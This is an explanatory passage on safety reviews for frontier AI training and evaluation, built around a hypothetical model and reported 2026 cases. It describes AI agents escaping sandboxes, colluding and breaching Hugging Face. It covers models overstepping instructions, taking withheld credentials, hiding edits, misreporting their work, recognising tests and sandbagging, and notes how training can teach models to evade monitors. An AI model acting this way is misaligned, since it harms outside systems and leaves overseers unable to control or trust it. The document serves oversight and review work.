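If a developer discards the attempts a monitor flags and trains on the rest, the model may learn over many rounds to evade the monitor. Suppose a model tries to cheat 100 times and the monitor catches 90. Once those 90 attempts are discarded, the only cheating that earns a reward is the cheating the monitor missed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what happens if OpenAI shuts down a misbehaving attempt but continues the training run. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details still needed working out and that the company was trying to be careful about this, according to a newsletter post by Mowshowitz. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid encouraging evasion, but does not explain how.

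Reviewers should ask for that explanation. It would also help to keep some monitors whose findings never influence training, so that the developer can check whether the model has learned to avoid the others.

### When graders read the reasoning

Many monitors depend on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to this reasoning was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert programming tests. During the training run, the model being monitored discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all of the training environments.

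Reading a model's reasoning to detect cheating works only while the model writes its reasoning candidly. If a grader lowers the score when the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Developers therefore try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some recent models during reinforcement learning. It built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically and used it to scan past training runs. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, reports that a grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, though it is unclear whether this is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of the affected part.

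OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- **Effect on the scores.** It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards.
- **Readability of the reasoning.** It measured how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning at different points in training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, with the same result, but did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
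- **Deliberate grading.** It trained models with graders that responded to certain features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training it tried did not substantially change these features. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely. The evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is damage that OpenAI's tests could miss. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning otherwise stayed readable. The reviewer put the probability that the training had suppressed something of this kind at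 about 3 per cent, with a question mark.

The penalty in this scenario would fall on 1.5 per cent of 0.1 per cent of attempts, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one could involve more training than most published experiments on the subject. OpenAI treats the size of its runs as a commercial secret, so outsiders cannot properly calculate how much training the penalty would affect.

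The review also usefully explains how much it depends on trust. OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions by adding information to its post. Readers should find the argument reasonable if they assume that OpenAI reported everything relevant, but not if they assume that it chose its evidence to reassure people. Heron's head of safety could avoid much of this difficulty by giving reviewers access to the training records.

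Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. Graders could see the reasoning in 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, written before OpenAI's disclosure, criticised Anthropic and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. The praise had reasonable grounds, since OpenAI's models often wrote openly about their intention to misbehave. But these candid samples could not rule out a fault affecting a small share of training.

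Heron's review sheet should therefore list "no grader sees the reasoning" as an assumption, with an automatic check before and during the run. A breach is more serious the more the safety case relies on readable reasoning. Redwood's researchers noted that Anthropic's risk report relied little on it, so the fault did limited damage to the report's argument. If Heron's safety case relies on a monitor that reads Heron's reasoning, a breach should reopen the decision to continue. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets for measuring how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, and other developers can use these as a starting point.

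Passing the check would not guarantee candid reasoning. Redwood's reviewer thought two other causes might well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. A model trained on an earlier model's outputs may copy unreliable reasoning from them, and rewards for good final answers can change how a model reasons.

### The Astra pause

OpenAI's decision to slow its training in the summer of 2026 is the clearest public example of a developer stopping part of a frontier run for safety reasons. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the decision on 18 August, and OpenAI published its own statement the same day.

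The statement covers several restrictions. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including Astra, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. A larger run for a future model remained on hold. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still paused because they did not meet the new security requirements.

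Altman told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and Yang reports that Altman considered no single event decisive. So OpenAI's reasons for holding its largest training run went beyond the failure of one sandbox. During the hold, it planned to use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but it relies on the larger model behaving like the smaller ones.

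OpenAI did not publish what result would allow the largest run to start, saying only that it wanted more evidence of alignment first. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a later restart means that the evidence was good or that the delay had become too expensive. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports a related criticism from Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses as a first step but wanted predictable and verifiable limits across the industry instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

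Anthropic's pause that summer has the same limitation. The company suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and resumed most of its reinforcement learning after adding a classifier. Some environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand. Anthropic's policy has stated since April that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but does not specify when to expect a pause.

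### Setting up a mid-training gate

Heron's developer can settle these questions before the run. The rules below are invented, though several adapt what OpenAI and Anthropic did:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| A planned checkpoint is ready | Run the tests in the plan before starting the next stage | The head of safety accepts the results |
| A checkpoint outscores Wren on the biology test | Pause the run | A new argument for safety, or a return to filtered data |
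| A score falls outside the forecast | Start no new training with tools | An explanation and a revised forecast |
| A monitor reports a possible escape from the sandbox | Pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The team has fixed the cause and tested the repair |
| A grader has seen Heron's reasoning | Stop using that grader | Return to an earlier checkpoint, or drop any claim that depends on the reasoning |
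| Monitoring stops working | Pause all training with tools | Monitoring works again, and someone has checked the gap |

The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI. When its system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Nolan describes this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's statement, the teams have to pause the activity themselves. An automatic pause would be safer at night, or when the researchers on duty badly want the run to finish.

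Several people should be able to stop the run without permission from the head of training, and restarting it should be harder. A research engineer who sees a suspicious alert can pause Heron at once, but only the head of safety can approve the restart, after someone outside the training team has examined the cause. Otherwise the people under the most pressure to meet the schedule could overrule the alarm. They may also tire of false alarms. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that people stop looking when a monitor keeps reporting minor problems, and Anthropic's wrongly dismissed warnings suggest the danger is real.

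A developer can pause part or all of a training run by ending one attempt, removing an environment, returning to an earlier checkpoint or suspending the whole run. In February 2026, after Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned to do this.

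The cost of going back depends mostly on how soon someone notices the fault. If Heron's training costs $2 million a day, discarding three days wastes $6 million, while discovering the same fault after 40 days could waste $80 million. Frequent tests are cheap by comparison. Monitoring is a larger regular expense, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of the computing used to run the models it monitors. A pause also delays the release and may help competitors, but the developer can use the chips for smaller experiments and safety tests in the meantime. Heron's developer should include a few weeks of pauses in its budget and release date from the start, so that the head of safety does not have to ask for an exception each time.

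## Evaluating the model

Once Heron finishes training, its developer has to decide whether to release it. The matching CRISP-DM phase, evaluation, has three tasks: judging the results against the business criteria, reviewing the whole project for anything the team overlooked, and deciding what to do next. Frontier developers have their own versions of the first and third tasks. They don't regularly review the whole project, although several of the safety failures that came to light in 2026 are the kind such a review should catch.

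### CRISP-DM's tasks at a frontier developer

A frontier developer tests for each outcome it wants to prevent, where the bank had a target for departures, and may ask an outside group to check its conclusions. That group can depend heavily on the developer for evidence. METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic to assess how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. An assessment like this can reveal faulty inferences but would probably miss errors in the underlying data.

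For the process review, Chapman and colleagues tell the team to look back over the project even if the model seems satisfactory, and to list any steps it missed or should repeat. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a good example of what such a review might find. Anthropic disclosed in August that classifiers meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Tests of the finished models could not have revealed this, because finding it required someone to check whether the classifiers were on.

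The *Risk Report* therefore covers part of what a process review would, but Anthropic publishes it periodically, so a model can be released before anyone has reviewed how it was developed. A review before Heron's release would go back through the sheets from the earlier gates. It would check whether the team tested the biology filter on other languages, as it had agreed to, and whether any grader saw Heron's reasoning. It would also establish who dismissed the warnings about faulty training environments and whether they were right to.

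The reviewer should be someone who did not run any of those stages, and would need wide access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants those investigating an AI agent's misbehavior to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. With the same access before release, a reviewer might find a fault before it caused an incident.

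When deciding what to do next, a frontier developer can release a model to some people and withhold it from others, an option that CRISP-DM does not list. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one model, released on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations have to apply to use it. Since the underlying model is the same, the case for releasing Fable has to rely on its safeguards, while the case for releasing Mythos also has to rely on Anthropic's choice of customers.

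### Kinds of test and kinds of argument

Developers test what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. An ability test might measure whether the model can break into a practice network. A behaviour test might record whether it cheats when given the chance. In a safeguard test, attackers try to get harmful help from the model despite its filters. Reviewers should keep these results separate because they support different arguments, which Clymer and colleagues distinguished in their 2024 paper on safety cases.

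The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the harm, however hard it or its user tries. Ability tests provide the evidence. This inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on who the users are, whether the filters work or what the model's goals are, but it no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough to do the harm.

The developer can then argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. It has to show that the safeguards work together, that attackers who know about them still fail, and that someone will notice and repair a breach. Training a model to refuse is rarely enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. It also warns that testing a model by attacking it depends on the attackers' skill and regularly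 misses failures.

If the danger comes from the model's own actions, the developer can argue that the model would not try to cause harm. Anthropic makes an argument of this kind in its August *Risk Report*, where it claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four reasons:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
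- Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

None of these reasons supports "very unlikely" by itself, so the claim depends on how they combine. Suppose a model were severely misaligned and each line of evidence had a 30 per cent chance of missing the misalignment. If the four were independent, the chance of all four missing it would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. If they all had the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent. A model that recognises tests could create such a blind spot for at least two of them, because Anthropic's good experience with earlier models presumably came partly from similar tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that test recognition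 may be more common than it believes.

### An inability argument from 2024

Goemans and colleagues developed an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Its main claim is that a model lacks abilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They break this down by identifying specific ways a model could contribute to an attack, deriving test tasks from each, defining the test conditions and connecting the results back to the claim.

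Suppose the threat is a novice who uses a model to attack a water company. The developer cannot test this on a real water company, so it builds a practice network that requires some of the same skills and is easier to break into. It gives the model good tools and several attempts. If the model fails, the developer argues that it would also fail at the real attack. The argument holds only if the list of threats is complete, the practice task really is easier than the attack, and the test brings out the model's full ability.

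The template was a proof of concept, and its main value was making these conditions explicit. The strongest models of late 2026 no longer meet the last condition. Anthropic's June system card describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model Anthropic had evaluated on cyber tasks, far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as exploit development. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's servers, which is stronger evidence than any practice network could provide. A developer could still use the template for a much weaker model, but for a frontier model it would have to base its argument on safeguards or the model's behaviour.

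The July attack also exposed a weakness in how developers usually define test conditions. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. A developer that tests one copy of a model at a time could therefore underestimate what many copies can do together, even if that copy has excellent tools.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose Heron's developer sends it 3,000 harmful requests and Heron refuses them all. Heron could still have a small failure rate, because a rare failure may not turn up in 3,000 attempts.

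If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. When p is small, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
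| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test doesn't show that it is. Whether 1,000 failures in a million are acceptable depends on the harm. They might be tolerable if each produced a rude reply, but not if each gave someone a usable plan for a weapon. A determined user can also keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

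The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 requests are 30 requests, each worded 100 ways, and the wording makes no difference to Heron, the developer has only 30 independent trials. The bound is then about 10 per cent, 100 times as high. Reviewers should ask how the team wrote the requests before accepting the number of trials.

More seriously, the bound covers only the kinds of use that the test sampled. Suppose all 3,000 requests were in English, and 10,000 of the next million harmful requests are in other languages. If Heron complies with half of those, it will fail 5,000 times, five times as many as the bound seemed to allow. The English result would still be correct, and another 30,000 English trials would not help. The developer has to test the other languages separately or block requests in them until it has. It can do this for languages because it knows which ones exist,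 but nobody can list every kind of request that a general-purpose model will receive.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that covers the right requests can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) reported that the model had in some cases recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which inflated its score for ability. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use.

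Anthropic now measures how often this recognition matters. An automated investigator examines the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognising the test appeared to shape something the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes the following figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card:

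| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 per cent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 per cent |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43 per cent |

The post's main complaint, which is fair, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour. The audit may still be a good guide to real use if the 43 per cent consists mostly of trivial choices, but it could be badly wrong if the model avoided serious misbehaviour in those transcripts. Readers of the system card cannot tell which is the case.

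A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, run with and without an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and the added line was much more obvious than the clues in most tests, so the fivefold drop is probably not typical. But a developer that ran only the labelled version could collect thousands of trials and still underestimate how often the model cheats without the label.

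The same post gives reviewers a reason not to rely on a model's own account of its work. An automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. These looked like false alarms at first because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest, but closer inspection showed that the numbers in its code differed from those it had described.

Heron's reviewers should therefore run each important behaviour test in at least two versions, one with strong signs that it is a test and one with weak signs, and report the difference in results. If the difference is large, they should use the worse figure and assume that Heron may behave even worse in real use. A small difference is reassuring only if Heron failed to recognise the version with weak signs as a test.

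### Tests that miss part of a model's ability

Ability tests can also produce scores that are too low, and sandbagging is one possible reason. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models scored lower on evaluations that looked safety-focused than on those that seemed to measure capability. A developer that relied on the safety-focused scores would underestimate how dangerous its model is.

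Clumsy testing is a more ordinary reason that an evaluation can understate a model's capabilities. When Anthropic asked expert teams to work on biology and chemistry-related tasks with Mythos 5.2, the teams reported significant operational problems, some of which Anthropic attributed to its products and tools rather than to the model. A hostile group with several months could fix such problems, so the trial may have understated how much the model would help them.

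The EU's code of practice requires developers to include a safety margin, which should cover weak testing, improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, and safeguards that turn out not to work. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out.

Heron's developer could base its margin on how much older models' scores rose when it retested them with better tools. Suppose their biology scores rose by up to 8 percentage points. If Heron scores 40 per cent, reviewers should treat this as 48 per cent, which is above the 45 per cent that Wren achieved in thorough testing. The claim that Heron is no better than Wren would then fail until someone had tested Heron just as thoroughly. The margin is a guess, because Heron may differ from past models, but leaving it out assumes that better tools would not raise Heron's score at all.

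### The attack on Hugging Face

Evaluators give a model powerful tools and switch off some of its safeguards to find out everything it can do. In July 2026 this made an evaluation more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The most active model was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work alone, in sandboxes without internet access.

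Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and those that could not solve their task began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, and then a way onto the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among those 198.

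METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and copied some private data. A few agents refused to take part, and one described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly unethical".

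OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the agents' attack on another company, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. Both found that the agents expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their answer in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and the agents already knew how to produce answers that it would have accepted, so the attack did not improve their scores.

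METR clearly states the limits of its account. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

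OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when staff could have stopped the evaluations for good:

| Date | What staff had found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI later concluded that early signals like these should have triggered a response sooner |
| 27 June | An ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages and scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
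| 5 to 7 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, which then failed | Staff repaired the service and resumed cyber evaluations |
| 19 to 20 July | A new security alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Staff stopped the runs and blocked the evaluation |

Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

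The decision on 7 July is the most useful one to study. By then, responders had closed the weaknesses they knew about, which would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary security fault. But the evaluation still contained impossible tasks, and the models still tended to work around obstacles, a habit their training had rewarded. They found a new way out within about a day. At a review gate at this point, reviewers would have asked why the agents had broken out, which the repair did not explain. The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents were communicating, although an internal team had seen some of it in May.

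OpenAI had not run its monitors on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than 100-fold. This is good news for customers, but it confirms that OpenAI had run its most dangerous models with the fewest protections.

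Anthropic and Meta reported similar problems in the following weeks. Both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Reviewing an evaluation before it starts

Like the training run, an evaluation of a frontier agent needs its own safety claim, such as "Testing Heron will not affect any system outside the test environment." Someone should review the evidence for it before the evaluation starts.

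For Heron's cyber test, the reviewers would need to know which safeguards the evaluators plan to switch off and what will replace them. A monitor that can stop the run should stay on even if the filter that blocks hacking must be switched off. The reviewers should check how many agents will run at once and whether they share any service, since OpenAI's agents found each other through a single shared service. They should also check that every task has a solution, or that an agent can report a task as broken without losing marks. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks, and has adopted clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

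The review will delay some tests, and stronger isolation may make them less realistic. For instance, an agent without a package service cannot install the software a real attacker would use. Heron's developer could start with a few agents and full monitoring, then remove restrictions one at a time. If an agent leaves the sandbox at any step, the evaluators should record this as both a security fault and an evaluation result, because it is important evidence about Heron's abilities and behaviour.

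### Who accepts the remaining risk

Whoever is responsible for the risk that remains at release needs a limit to judge it against. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier developers mostly set their own limits, and some treat a capability threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others treat it as a signal to add safeguards. This makes it hard for outsiders to compare two developers' decisions, even when both have tested for the same danger.

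Developers also tend to judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers rarely explain how they add the risks up, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. Engineers in other fields sometimes accept an increase in one risk if another falls by at least as much. This seems hard to apply to Heron, because better protection against cyberattacks would not help the victims of a biological weapon, and nobody can measure both risks well enough to know whether the trade was fair. A simple rule that each catastrophic risk must be acceptable on its own is easier to defend, although several acceptable risks could still add up to an unacceptable total.

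Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases are the right basis for these decisions. Engineers developed them for mature technology with well-understood hazards. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so it could give a false sense of safety. This is a serious objection, but a decision-maker without a safety case would face the same unknown dangers and know less about what the release depends on.

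Barrett and colleagues raise a different problem: the person who approves a release may not understand the case for it. A good safety case used to prove that somebody understood the system. Now staff work under time pressure and AI can write much of the text, so a safety case may be produced without anyone understanding the system. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement, backed by evidence that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers have designed tests for these skills but have not yet tried them on anyone.

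Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how much can depend on such a person's judgement. The company had to decide whether the model had reached its higher biology threshold, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic had found this harder to decide over time. In June it concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

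The answer for Mythos 5.2 was again no. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of the trial with expert teams. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

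The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion, because judgement about ideas and details is much of what a rare expert would contribute. The scores are weaker evidence about a well-funded group that has months to work and can fix the model's mistakes. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would predict a sudden leap in ability, and asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

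Heron's developer should answer that question before its own trial. It might decide, for example, that a single feasibility score of 6 out of 10 crosses the threshold, and that graders from outside the company will award the scores. The figure would be partly arbitrary, and the head of safety could still release Heron after a score of 7, but they would have to explain in writing why they now accepted a result that had seemed alarming before the trial.

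## Reviewing use inside the company before release

The developer's own staff will probably have been using Heron for weeks by the time its expert trial ends. CRISP-DM has no separate decision about internal use, because its only deployment phase comes after evaluation. The bank's analysts have little use for a half-tested forecast of which customers will leave, but a model that writes good code is especially useful to people who build models, so they want it as soon as it works.

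Anthropic gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly on 7 April. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release a model it calls Model 2, so a developer that reviewed models only before release would never review it. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview.

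### What internal use puts at risk

Staff may work with fewer safeguards than customers, because filters designed to stop outsiders also hinder research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* disclosed a case of unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

A model used inside the company may also have access to source code, passwords, research computers and its own weights. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, describes the model's wide use in research, model training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things Anthropic was worried about.

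The update describes six ways internal use could lead to later harm. Four involve AI development. The model could put less effort into safety research in general, sabotage particular safety projects, leave weaknesses in code for a future model to exploit, or poison a future model's training data. The other two are that the model could steal its own weights or run a hidden copy of itself on the company's computers. If Heron helps write the tests for its successor, the successor's reviewers will depend on work that Heron could have sabotaged.

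The developer could avoid all this by keeping Heron away from staff until evaluation is complete, but it would lose some of its best evidence. Anthropic relies on monitored internal use as its main way of dealing with models that recognise when they are being tested. In one exercise, it trained a model to put faults into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed the problem, but Anthropic's monitoring detected it. Heron's developer therefore needs a gate that lets some staff use Heron before evaluation is complete, without giving it unrestricted access within the company.

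### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic let staff start using earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. Because Mythos Preview improved so much in training, the company kept its first usable version out of internal agent tools, such as the programming tool Claude Code, for 24 hours and gave it only to a small group of testers.

Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel:

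- An automated auditor looked for bad behaviour. It also tested a variant in which the team had suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.
- The team replayed a week of real requests from staff to coding agents and monitored what the model did with them.
- Other tests measured whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it was hiding dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning.
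- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team also looked at the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation before they lifted the block.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told a user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. It sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted proofs it knew were wrong.

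Anthropic later identified several weaknesses in the review. The team had not tested the model hard enough in long sessions, the setting that worried it most, partly because the automated auditor could not easily simulate them convincingly. A small group of testers could not match the variety of work the whole staff would bring, and the short window encouraged them to look for blatant failures. The team also needed to rehearse its tests on an earlier version.

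### What the review missed

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. While preparing internal technical material for a colleague, it put the material on a public web page. It searched the memory of running programs and found login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Once, after finding a way to edit files without permission, it kept its edits out of the change history.

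In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a sandbox and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic concluded that the model had been taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal. The 24-hour review therefore seems to have been right about the model's goals, but it did not reveal how much damage the model could do even without harmful goals. The company admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. It had seen loosely similar cheating while monitoring training, but did not know how that would carry over to real work.

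Even a better-designed day of tests would probably have missed the rarest behaviour. Monitoring of staff sessions found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions (individual responses), and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000. A team would need at least 30,000 independent completions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of the first, and at least 1.5 million for the second. These figures assume the tests resemble real work.

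The monitoring also had gaps. Figures in the Anthropic update imply that one monitor flagged about 100 of every 10,000 exchanges it examined, and that a second filter kept about 5 of those. Researchers then read roughly 50 sessions a week. The monitor twice flagged Mythos Preview for deleting large numbers of computing jobs, but the second filter dropped both cases, probably because it focused on the most catastrophic risks. A METR researcher's best strategy for evading the monitor worked almost every time.

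Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that tests before deployment can't be the main means of control. They want developers to rely more on staged access, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. The incidents support their view, but the monitoring in those cases worked after the fact, and a developer cannot reliably take back a document its model has published. The model's access on its first day therefore matters as much as how closely it is monitored.

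### The dispute over the February Risk Report

Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* on the same day it gave staff Mythos Preview. The most capable model in the report was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's safety policy at the time required the report to cover an internal model if the company determined that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this included any model the company was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

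Critics thought Mythos Preview should have been in the report. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a special review, and it later described the model's misalignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the company's defence, a small increase in a very low risk may not be "significant", and wide use in research need not be fully autonomous. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* examines these arguments in detail and finds it unclear whether Anthropic broke its rules on internal use.

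The post also finds that the policy set no deadline for deciding whether an internal model was in scope. The 30-day limit for publishing an analysis began only with that decision, so a slow decision would delay the analysis too. The public evidence makes it easier to show that the rule was badly drafted than that it was broken. Heron's developer can avoid the problem by deciding, before any staff get access to Heron, whether the model belongs in its next risk report.

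### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often looked for a way out.

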